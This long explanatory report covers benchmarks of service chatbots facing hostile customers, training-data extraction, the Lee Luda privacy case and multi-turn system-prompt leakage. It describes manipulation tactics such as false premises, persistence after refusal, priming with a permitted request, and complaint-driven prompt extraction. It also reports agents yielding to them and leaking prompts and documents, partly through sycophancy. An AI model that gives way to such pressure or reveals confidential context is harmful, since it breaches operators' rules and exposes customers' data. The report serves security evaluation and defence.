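Sierra, which developed τ-bench, reports that leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks on the first try. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many models, runs the airline part of *τ²-Bench* to compare hosting providers. GPT-5.1 had the top score on 20 November 2026, at 80.0%.

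Neither figure is good evidence of how agents handle hostile customers. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks in the newer version into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act, but even when the agent must refuse, the simulated customer has no plan for getting around the refusal. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this "benevolence bias", the tendency of simulated users to be more cooperative than real ones. The failures also include mistakes such as charging for the wrong number of bags, which harm the customer but aren't evidence of how the agent would handle a liar.

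### Turning the customers hostile

Nakash and colleagues at IBM turned τ-bench into a security test in June 2025. Their attack system, CRAFT, splits the attacker's work among several models. One picks out the relevant parts of the policy, others plan what to claim and what to leave out, and the last one talks to the agent. They compared CRAFT with τ-bench's plain customer, who asks for something the policy forbids without using any strategy. They ran each of 20 airline tasks and 30 retail tasks four times, with up to 30 turns per conversation.

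The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that ended in the forbidden action, with GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Agent | Airline, plain customer | Airline, CRAFT | Shop, plain customer | Shop, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.3% | 71.3% | 6.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.5% | 67.5% | 3.3% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
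| Qwen2.5 70B | 58.8% | 80.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

The airline agents often broke their rules even when a customer made a plain request without manipulation. GPT-4o did so often enough to account for more than half of CRAFT's 70% success rate. DeepSeek-V3 did so about half the time, so manipulation added almost nothing.

CRAFT's advantage came mainly from planning the deception. The success rate against GPT-4o fell to 46.6% without the model that planned it and to 55.0% without the model that studied the policy. A well-known general method for getting around safety training succeeded in 35.0% of attempts, less often than asking plainly.

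Nakash and colleagues saw three broad patterns in the successful conversations. Attackers presented a hypothetical or false situation in which the request would be allowed, left out facts that would disqualify them, or kept pressing after a refusal. When an attacker brought back a false premise that the agent had rejected early on, the agent often accepted it. However, an attack usually failed once the agent recognised the bad intent or refused firmly.

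### Why the airline figure is so much higher

The two parts of the test count different things as violations. For the airline part, the researchers ran an agent told to fulfil every request regardless of policy, and compared its actions with the correct ones. They inspected each difference by hand and kept the 20 of the 50 tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket or adding insurance after the purchase.

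The shop's customers mostly wanted things they were entitled to, so the researchers added the authentication rule. An agent that skipped authentication would then break the rules even when processing an ordinary return.

The shop's rule is much easier to follow because it applies to everyone in the same way and the agent satisfies it by calling one tool. An agent applying the airline's rules has to combine the fare class, membership level, insurance and reason for cancelling, and the customer can lie about some of these. The 70.0% and 2.5% figures come from different kinds of rule, so the gap between them is no evidence that shops are safer than airlines.

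Nakash and colleagues also report higher figures for the shop, 6.7% for GPT-4o and 46.7% for Qwen2.5 70B, which are the shares of tasks in which at least one of four attempts succeeded. GPT-4o skipped authentication in 3 of 120 attempts.

### Four attempts at the same task

The statistic behind those higher figures is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds for the attacker. If the researchers ran a task *n* times and the attacker succeeded *c* times, the estimate for that task is

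pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, all failed. If an attacker succeeds in one of four attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 3/4, or 25%, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%, and pass@4 is 100%. The published figure is the average over all tasks.

Yao and colleagues use a similar-looking measure, pass^*k*, which is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. It fits the case of an honest customer, who needs the agent to get it right every time, but not that of an attacker, who needs to succeed only once.

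If the agent had independently had a 70% chance of breaking its rules on each attempt at every airline task, the chance of it breaking them at least once in four attempts would have been 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%. The observed figure was 85%, so the agent never broke its rules on three of the 20 tasks. The published averages for one, two, three and four attempts also show how often it broke them on each task, because only one set of whole numbers fits all four averages.

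| Successful attacks out of four | Tasks, plain customer | Tasks, CRAFT | Tasks expected if every attempt had a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 0.2 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Three | 4 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Four | 4 | 11 | 4.8 |

GPT-4o broke its rules under CRAFT every time in eleven tasks and never in three, so the 70% average describes few of the tasks. CRAFT mainly turned tasks in which GPT-4o had sometimes or never broken its rules into ones in which it always did.

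Trying again therefore helps an attacker less than the average success rate suggests. A second attempt raised the success rate from 70.0% to 79.2%, but it would have risen to 91% if the attempts had been independent. It helps an attacker more to be in the right situation, such as holding a kind of ticket whose rules the agent handles badly. The clustering is partly good news for the operator, because fixing a few situations could prevent most violations.

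Successes at ordinary tasks are also concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the original shop tasks on a single try. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed the same task eight times in a row in only 2% of cases, but the actual figure was close to 25%.

### How far the 2025 results reach

The airline result is imprecise because it is based on only 20 tasks. Even if these were a random sample of forbidden requests, the true share on which the agent gives way at least once in four attempts could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The sample was not random, though, because the researchers used the tasks already in τ-bench.

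The customers were language models that knew the agent's full policy. Some companies publish their rules, but few customers will have studied them, so the test probably overstates the danger in this respect. It also understates the danger, because CRAFT did not learn from one attempt to the next, whereas a real customer who fails in one chat can open another and avoid the same mistake.

All five agents are also out of date, and nobody seems to have published results for the same tasks on the leading models of late 2026. Nakash and colleagues tried some simple defences, which reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

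### Attackers who cannot see the policy

In a test published by Hashemi Rad and colleagues in November 2026, the simulated customer sees neither the agent's policy nor its tools and has to learn from the agent's replies. The customer starts with a believable story and changes tactics when the agent resists, for example by adding urgency, claiming authority or mentioning an earlier approval. Each attack tries to get the agent to do something its policy explicitly forbids. The shop has 33 tools. There are 17 basic attack scenarios, each in nine versions with different names, orders and amounts.

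In *TACT-Bench*, a customer that has run out of tactics asks for a permitted alternative if there is one, and the agent should provide it. The overall failure rate counts an agent as failing if it makes a forbidden tool call or does not complete that legitimate request, but only the forbidden call is an unauthorised response.

| Model | Forbidden tool call | Legitimate request not completed | Overall failure rate |
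|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 23.5% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 20.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.9% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.6% | 19.0% | 42.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 23.5% | 48.4% |

Rounding and a few other unauthorised changes account for the small differences between the columns. The three open-weight models at the bottom made forbidden calls about twice as often as the others or more. All six models failed to complete the legitimate request at about the same rate, so the overall figure understates the differences in how often they made forbidden calls.

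The ranking is tentative because the test used few scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 made forbidden calls in nine of 149 conversations, and all nine could be versions of a single scenario. After accounting for the small number of scenarios, Hashemi Rad and colleagues found a margin of error of about 18 percentage points in either direction on one model's overall failure rate.

The failure rate also varied by situation. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate was 0% when the customer tried to return a final-sale item and 1.9% when they tried to swap an item in a pending order, but 75.9% for redirecting a password reset link and 92.6% for changing the contact details used for account recovery. The last two situations resemble the Instagram takeovers, in which attackers had reset links sent to their own addresses. But these rates include legitimate requests that the agent didn't complete, so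 the share of conversations in which it would have handed over an account may be much lower.

In a second version of the test, the customer first makes an unrelated, permitted request, such as naming someone to collect an order, and then begins the attack in the same conversation. This raised the average overall failure rate from 39.3% to 56.3%, and every model failed more often. Conversation length does not explain the increase, because similarly long conversations without the extra request did not produce it. Forgetting the policy does not explain it either, because two of the models failed about as often when the researchers sent them the whole policy again just before the attack (51.3%) as they did without the reminder (50.4%).

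The effect varied widely across the 17 scenarios. The failure rate for claiming a promotional credit after a purchase rose from 7.4% to 90.8%, while the rate fell slightly in three other scenarios. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust built up by the first request. That may be right, but general trust should have had a more even effect, so something specific to certain combinations of tasks may be involved.

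Comparing these figures with those from 2025 does not reveal whether models have improved, because the tasks were different. GPT-4o broke the rule in 2.5% of attacks on its shop, where it only had to remember to authenticate people. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol broke its rules in 12.4% of attacks on a different shop, where it had to judge stories about refunds, damaged furniture and lost approvals.

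### Agents that work for a bank

Banking agents did worse in August 2026, though on a stricter definition of success. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models on 107 fraud attempts against a simulated bank with 17 tools and 698 internal documents. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the attempts safely, followed by Nemotron-3 Ultra (57.9%), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (53.3%) and gpt-oss-120b (49.5%).

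The remaining 35% to 51% include failures in which nothing was stolen. To pass, an agent might also have to recognise the warning sign, give the right reason when it passes the case to a human, and log what it did, so an agent that refused a transfer for the wrong reason could fail. Pai and Xian call the results preliminary. They ran each task only once, and a small language model graded the transcripts without checking the tool calls or the database, so some agents that passed may have done something unsafe.

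Of the types of fraud tested, every model did worst on money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts, and handled only one or two of nine such cases safely. Checking identity does not help in these cases because the verified account holder makes the request. The models did better against attempts to extract customer data, handling five to eight of nine safely.

The models also struggled when the evidence came early in the conversation. In 17 cases, an otherwise acceptable request became unsafe because of something the caller had already said or tried, such as admitting that the money belonged to someone else. The best model handled nine of these safely and the two weakest handled four. The agents gave too little weight to what had happened earlier, unlike in the refund disputes in which a chatbot relies too heavily on a previous claim.

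These agents struggle with banking work even when the customer is honest. Pai and Xian reused the bank from τ-Knowledge, another of Sierra's tests. When Sierra released it in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of legitimate tasks on the first try, and supplying the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%. Scores have changed since then, but some of the failures in *FraudBench* probably reflect the difficulty of the rules more than the skill of the fraudster. Agents received the relevant documents in the main *FraudBench* runs, and when Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

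The simulated fraudster may also have been weaker than a determined human. Pai and Xian used a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, for the role because stronger safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 often refused to play a criminal.

*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, also supports testing them in live conversation. It compared the same attacks with a passive user and with one who interacted with the agent. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time with the passive user and 41.1% with the interactive one. Each rate comes from 1,960 trials pooled across models and subjects.

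### What the developers and competitions measure

The companies that build the models report much lower failure rates, but for a different kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, covers tests in which users try to override the developer's or operator's instructions. GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.01% of these attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

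The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made forbidden calls in 12.4% of the attacks in *TACT-Bench*, roughly 250 times the rate in OpenAI's test. The two figures are compatible because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's test measures prompt injection in the narrow sense, but a customer in *TACT-Bench* may instead lie about a fact, such as a supervisor's approval, and ranking instructions correctly does not help the model detect the lie. *TACT-Bench* also counts whole conversations, in which the customer can try several approaches.

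OpenAI's card includes other, related tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases, and in 7.4% when it had a policy on asking for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.8% of cases without the policy and 4.3% with it. This suggests newer models are more careful with other people's money, but the tests measure unintended harm to the user and involve no customer trying to cheat.

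Public red-teaming competitions have a similar gap. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has collected 1,810 attacks from competitions it held in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed (pass@15) was 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks used against OpenAI's models were instructions hidden in web pages, files and other material that an agent reads, so they measure the risk to customers more than the risk that customers will manipulate the agent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

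Anthropic's standard safety tests don't cover a shop's refund rules either. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the tests as covering its own usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. No late-2026 system card seems to report how often a persistent customer talks the model into a refund that the operator forbids, and no large public competition seems to have tested this.

No operator seems to publish how often its live agent breaks its rules, which would also depend on how many customers try to make it do so. Suppose a company handles 100,000 conversations a month and its agent breaks its rules in 12% of attacks. If one customer in 1,000 is hostile, that makes 12 breaches a month, and if one in 100 is, it makes 120. Simulations provide estimates of how often attacks succeed, but there is no public estimate of how many customers are hostile.

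## Can a conversation draw out the data a chatbot was trained on?

There seems to be no public case of a customer persuading a deployed service chatbot, over several turns, to reproduce its training data. Researchers have recovered such data from models they had themselves fine-tuned on conversations, but they used access that a chat window does not offer. The fraudsters in *FraudBench* who asked a simulated bank's agent for customer data wanted records the agent could look up, not its training data.

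### How a model memorises text

A language model memorises a training example when it stores that particular example in its weights and can reproduce it. Memorisation is a side effect of training, which adjusts the weights to make each token of the training text more probable, given the text before it. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The model can usually reduce this penalty by learning general patterns, such as that "patience" often follows "thank you for your" in a support chat.

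No general pattern predicts one customer's phone number. A model that has not stored the number can only give each digit a probability of about 1/10, which adds about 2.3 per digit to the training loss, or 18.4 for eight digits. The model can reduce that loss only by storing the number. If the number appears in ten training examples, the loss counts ten times and each appearance pushes the weights in the same direction, so repeated text is more likely to be stored in the weights.

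Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against their full training data. One model reproduced 48.5% of the sequences that occurred at least ten times in its training data, but only 0.9% of those that occurred once. That comparison involved only 26 sequences, and the figures for another model were 2.8% and 0.2%. Much repeated text is boilerplate, such as software licences, which is easier to predict even if a model hasn't memorised it, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

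### Telling memory from a good guess

A chatbot that writes a plausible phone number may have made it up. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that when a sentence calls for an email address, a model asked to continue it almost always writes something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists. The researchers therefore counted only addresses they could find in the training data. In 5,000 replies to an almost empty prompt, the open model GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages in its training data.

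An attacker usually can't search the training data and has to rely on membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The usual clue is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, it is

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*( *x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁ ) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and a perplexity of 10 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. An eight-digit phone number that was not in the training data has a perplexity of about 10, counting each digit as a token. If the model gives every digit a 90% probability, the perplexity is only 1.1, which is hard to explain unless the model has stored the number. But low perplexity is not evidence of memorisation for a common phrase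 such as "thank you for your patience", which any model trained on English would predict well.

To separate memorisation from good guessing, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have been trained on. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. A test on the older passages alone would have counted all 7.5% as memorised, although good guessing could account for about a quarter of them. When the test required 50 tokens, the model reproduced them in 0.74% of the older passages and in only one newer passage, which turned out to contain text from its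 training data.

The same idea provides a test for a single suspicious text. The researchers score how readily the model generates it, do the same for *N* comparable texts from outside the training data, and calculate

*p̂* = (1 + number of outside texts that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If 999 outside texts all score lower, *p̂* is 0.001, which means a text the model had never seen would score this high only about once in a thousand tests. The result becomes less reliable as the outside texts differ more from the suspicious one.

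A model may also have memorised text that nobody could realistically extract. Using a newer book by the same author for comparison, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage, far more attempts than a customer would make in a chat window.

### Recovering requests from a booking chatbot

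In March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published the most direct test on a service chatbot, *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on 8,438 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a public dataset in which people book restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services. At each turn, this kind of chatbot writes a record of what the customer has asked for so far, such as an expensive Chinese restaurant in the north of town, and other software uses the record to search a database.

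The researchers tried to recover these records rather than the customers' own words, because the model was trained only to predict the records and what followed them. They had the model generate records with no dialogue before them, ranked the results by how likely they were to come from the training data, and checked the top 100. The table shows precision, the share that matched the training data. A "value" is a single detail, such as a restaurant's name or a departure time.

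| What the attacker supplied | Ranking | Single values | Full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Ordinary perplexity | 67% | 26% |
| No hint | The researchers' own measure | 76% | 42% |
| Part of a real record | The researchers' own measure | 100% | Over 70% |

Each figure is the best result from several ways of generating records. The researchers' own measure improved on perplexity by correcting for details to which the model assigns a high probability in any context. Ranking made a large difference. Without it, the simplest method's precision was only about 15% for both values and records. With hints, the researchers recovered thousands of records in total.

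The 100% and 70% figures are weak evidence of what a customer could do, because the hints were fragments of real training records, so an attacker would already have to know part of someone's booking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such fragments could leak through debugging logs, outside service providers or connected apps. The attack did not involve persuading the chatbot of anything. It required the probability of each possible next word and a way to make the model start writing a record without a preceding conversation. An ordinary chat window returns only text, and the operator's software decides where the customer's words go in the model's input.

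The matches are also weaker evidence than they appear. A generated record counted as correct if its details appeared together in any training record, even one with further details. For example, the paper lists a train on a Friday for two people as a recovered record. If parties range from one to eight people, there are only 56 combinations of day and party size, and most of them probably occur somewhere in thousands of dialogues. A program that combined common options at random would often match a training record too. Without hints, the correct records contained fewer than three details on average.

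The kind of comparison Cooper and colleagues recommend would show how much guessing inflated the results. The researchers could have checked the generated records against similar dialogues not used in training, but they report no such baseline. They also report no results for the original Llama 2, which might have produced some of the same records before fine-tuning. Since MultiWOZ is public, Llama 2's original training data might even have included some of the dialogues.

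Some of the results do fit memorisation through repetition. Precision fell as the hint grew and rose again only once the hint contained more than six details, although researchers usually expect a longer hint to make memorised text easier to recover. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how they prepared the data. Every turn became a separate training example that included the record so far, so a price range given in the first of ten turns appeared in all ten examples, while a detail from the last turn appeared in one. Longer records were therefore rarer in training. But guessing could also produce part of this pattern, because a short combination is more likely to match something by chance.

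### Personal details in medical and legal chats

A second experiment, in May 2026, ruled out most of these alternative explanations. For *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) extended medical and legal questions from Reddit into multi-turn conversations. They gave each user an invented identity, including an email address, a city and a date of birth, and had the chatbot use such details in its replies, for example when drafting a letter to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the conversations.

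The attacker tries to recover a particular person's details. The table shows how often the correct answer was among the attacker's 50 best guesses in the medical data, before and after fine-tuning. Because the identities were invented, the original model could not have learned them before fine-tuning, so its results show how often guessing alone succeeds.

| Detail | Attacker knows only the name | Attacker has the conversation with personal details removed |
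|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% before, 15.9% after | 9.0% before, 20.8% after |
| City | 11.1% before, 15.7% after | 8.0% before, 22.6% after |
| Date of birth | 0% before, 0.2% after | 0% before, 2.6% after |

The attacker could get some email addresses from the original model because addresses tend to resemble their owners' names. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the success rate, which is good evidence that the model had memorised some of the conversations. But the attacker still failed in most cases, and even a success meant only that the correct address was among up to 50 candidates, with no way to be sure which one it was. The attacker almost never recovered dates of birth, which are harder to guess.

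Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's problem, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses found within five guesses by 13.8 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter model, by 4.8 points in the 7-billion version, and not at all in a 3-billion version. Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and attacked it through Google's developer interface. When the attacker had only a name, the share of email addresses found within 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%.

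This attack also needed next-word probabilities, which Google's interface supplied for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Customers don't get these probabilities if the operator shows them only the finished reply. Companies such as T-Tech train chatbots on real conversations, but the risk shown here comes mainly from people with developer access to the model.

### The Lee Luda case

The best-known case of a public chatbot exposing private messages happened in South Korea, and it probably did not involve memorisation. In December 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a companion chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which attracted over 750,000 users in less than a month. Scatter Lab had built it from private messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, that people had submitted to the company's relationship advice apps.

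Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the chatbot then began to include app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. It also made hateful remarks about minorities. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021 but insisted that the company had already removed names, email addresses and all numbers from the data, as Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*.

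South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission reached a different conclusion in April. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the decision. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting their names, phone numbers and addresses. It had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a separate response database and programmed the chatbot to choose its replies from them.

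A chatbot that replies with a stored message can reveal an address that its weights do not contain. The 2021 survey *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* gives Lee Luda as an example of "unintended memorization", but the regulator's description suggests that the chatbot copied the details from the database. If so, the company needed to clean the database.

The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations. A mention of "new service development" in the apps' terms did not count as consent to use the messages for a chatbot. The company had also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab had posted a further 1,431 messages, including 22 first names and 34 locations, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where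 anyone could read them.

Some of the users sued. On 12 June 2025 a Seoul court rejected Scatter Lab's defence that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that the training was scientific research, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Scatter Lab appealed, and the outcome does not seem to be public.

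### Extraction from production models

Production models, the ones companies offer to the public, have also reproduced training text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a simple, repetitive prompt to make an earlier version of ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce verbatim training data. The method exploited a technical weakness and involved no persuasion.

More recent work recovered far longer passages, though mostly from famous books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first *Harry Potter* book each model reproduced nearly word for word in one run. The settings differed between models, so the results are not a ranking.

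| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered no more than 10% of the text. Ahmed and colleagues informed the companies and waited 90 days before publishing, but their method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

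These extractions took many successive requests, but the later ones mostly asked the model to continue. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and supplied the opening words. Popular books probably appear many times in training data, in full or in quotation, so models are more likely to memorise them than a support chat that appears once. The experiment shows that safeguards on production models don't reliably block memorised text, but it doesn't estimate how easily someone could extract a customer's address.

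Fine-tuning can also enable a chatbot to reproduce text that it had seemed unable to reproduce. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the ordinary version of GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 test books. After fine-tuning on one novelist's work, models reproduced long passages from books by other authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic text had almost no such effect. Whether fine-tuning on support chats would make a model reproduce more of its training data is an open question, so an operator cannot assume that a fine-tuned model is as unlikely to do so as the original.

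Ordinary prompts seem to draw out much less. Barmina and colleagues prompted their three models with everyday sentences that did not occur in the training data and with the openings of training documents. At most 0.03% of the replies to everyday sentences were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of the continuations of training documents. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from document openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates. A service chatbot never runs without a prompt, because its system prompt comes first. The three models had no chatbot training, so the exact rates may not apply to service chatbots.

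### Why a public case would be hard to prove

Several turns of conversation could in principle make extraction easier. A customer could use them to supply context about a target, which raised success rates in the experiment by Furukawa and Oprea, or to keep pressing the chatbot after it refuses. But persuasion can only overcome a refusal, so it cannot extract details that the model did not store. A chatbot pressed for a phone number can easily invent one.

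The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that extraction does not happen, because outsiders would struggle to recognise it. A customer who receives a stranger's address cannot tell whether it came from the model's weights, came from a database or was made up. To find out, the operator would have to search its training data and check what its tools returned during the chat. An operator that found a match would have little reason to announce it, although privacy law might require it to notify the people affected. Many operators also use a general model without fine-tuning it on their own customers' chats, so its weights contain none of those chats unless the developer trained on them.

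### Cleaning the training data

An operator can avoid the problem entirely by not training on customer conversations. If it trains on them, it can remove personal details first. Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio, a Microsoft program that finds such details and replaces them with labels such as PERSON. Presidio detected email addresses better than locations, and it left nearly half of the locations in the text. It also mislabeled some medication quantities as dates of birth.

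Removing details also made the chatbot less useful. General measures of quality worsened only slightly, with perplexity on the medical data rising from 2.37 to 2.47. But the model had learned to write the labels. When a task, such as editing a letter, required personal details that the user had just provided, only 64.3% of the medical replies and 84.8% of the legal ones were free of labels, compared with 100% before scrubbing. The main results include the loss of usefulness and the details that scrubbing missed, but not how much scrubbing reduced the attack's success.

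Removing duplicates from the training data should make a chatbot less likely to reproduce it, but the evidence is indirect. Barmina and colleagues found that models reproduced repeated text more often, but they did not train the same model with and without the duplicates. Deleting identical documents would also miss much of the repetition in service data. A customer who contacts a company ten times may give the same phone number in ten conversations that otherwise differ.

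Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one training example. In its usual form, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise during training. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible trained models, the method guarantees

P( training on *D* gives a model in *S* ) ≤ e^ε · P( training on *D*′ gives a model in *S* ) + δ

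The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a given example was in the data. At ε = 0.1, including one conversation can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, apart from the small allowance δ. The protection weakens if a customer appears in many examples, unless the operator treats all of that customer's conversations as a single example. Without this grouping, ten conversations raise ε to 1, so including them can multiply the probability by about 2.7, rather than 1.11.

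This guarantee is much stronger than scrubbing's, because it does not depend on recognising which words are personal. But the noise also makes it harder for the model to learn what the operator wants to teach it. Furukawa and Oprea did not test differential privacy themselves, but they cite earlier work in which it made models substantially less useful at the levels needed to protect personal details.

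Zhang and colleagues proposed two changes to the training of booking chatbots but tested neither. The first is to use each whole dialogue as one training example and record only what is new at each turn. A price range given in the first turn would then appear in one record instead of being repeated in all the later ones. This would require more memory and data.

Their second proposal is that the model should copy details from the current conversation and never generate them from memory. If the customer has not mentioned a phone number, the model should leave that field blank. Developers could encourage this by randomly replacing or removing details during training, making the same change in the dialogue and the record. The model would still learn where a phone number belongs but would be less likely to memorise any particular one. Realistic replacements might also avoid the problem that Furukawa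 and Oprea found with labels, since the model would learn to write ordinary names and numbers.

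## What other confidential material can a chatbot give away?

A chatbot can disclose anything its software gives the model as input, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, and customer records fetched by tool calls. This risk exists even if the operator never trains on customer conversations. Researchers have extracted such text far more easily than memorised training data, although many of the leading models of late 2026 did not reveal a secret in their system prompt during the largest recent test.

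### Why this text is easier to disclose

A model rarely memorises a phone number that appears only once in its training data, but it receives any phone number in the transcript in full on every run. A chatbot also has to copy from the transcript as part of its normal work, such as when it confirms an order or quotes the returns rules.

Often the only barrier is an instruction telling the chatbot not to repeat certain parts of the text it receives. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that labels such as "system" and "user" are conventions. The model receives everything as one stream of text and has to learn in training which parts take priority over others. Rich Harang of the chip company Nvidia said at a security conference in August 2025 that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it" (quoted in SC Media's *Black Hat*, 2025).

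The risk that a chatbot reveals confidential material depends on how the material enters its context. The system prompt is present in every conversation, but a document appears only when a search retrieves it. Another customer's record appears only if a tool call fetches it, so a chatbot can't reveal one if its tools return only the logged-in customer's data.

### Prompt leakage over two turns

In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had ten models answer questions about news, finance, law and medicine. Each model's prompt contained task instructions and two short documents relevant to the question. In the first turn, a simulated user asked an ordinary question and added a request for the contents of the prompt. In the second turn, the user complained that the model had not disclosed the contents as directed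 and repeated the request.

On average, the models leaked part or all of the prompt in 17.7% of first turns and 86.2% of second turns. The rate for GPT-4 rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, while the rate for Gemini 1.0 Pro rose least, from 28.7% to 43.2%. The leaks included documents as well as instructions. After the second turn, the seven commercial models had disclosed the documents in about 73% of conversations.

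The first-turn average is probably too high. A program flagged a leak when a reply reproduced at least 90% of the instructions or the documents. The researchers checked 100 replies from each turn by hand and found that only 64% of the flagged first-turn replies were real leaks, compared with 96% in the second turn. Correcting for these false alarms would lower the averages to about 11% and 83%, a steeper increase.

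Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to sycophancy. They tested this by varying what each message contained:

| First message | Second message | Leakage in the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Complaint | 21.0% |
| Question | Complaint and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Request | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Complaint and request | 86.5% |

In the third row, the user only repeated the request, and leakage still rose from about 17% in the first turn to 47.2%. One likely reason is that the model could answer a genuine question in the first message and ignore the rest, while the second message contained only the request.

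Adding the complaint raised leakage by another 39 points, though some of that gap may come from differences in how the requests were worded between the rows. The complaint resembles the challenges that made Claude 1.3 admit to mistakes it had not made. But a model trained to follow instructions might react the same way when told it had missed one, whether or not it had a tendency to please users.

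### Do newer models still leak their prompts?

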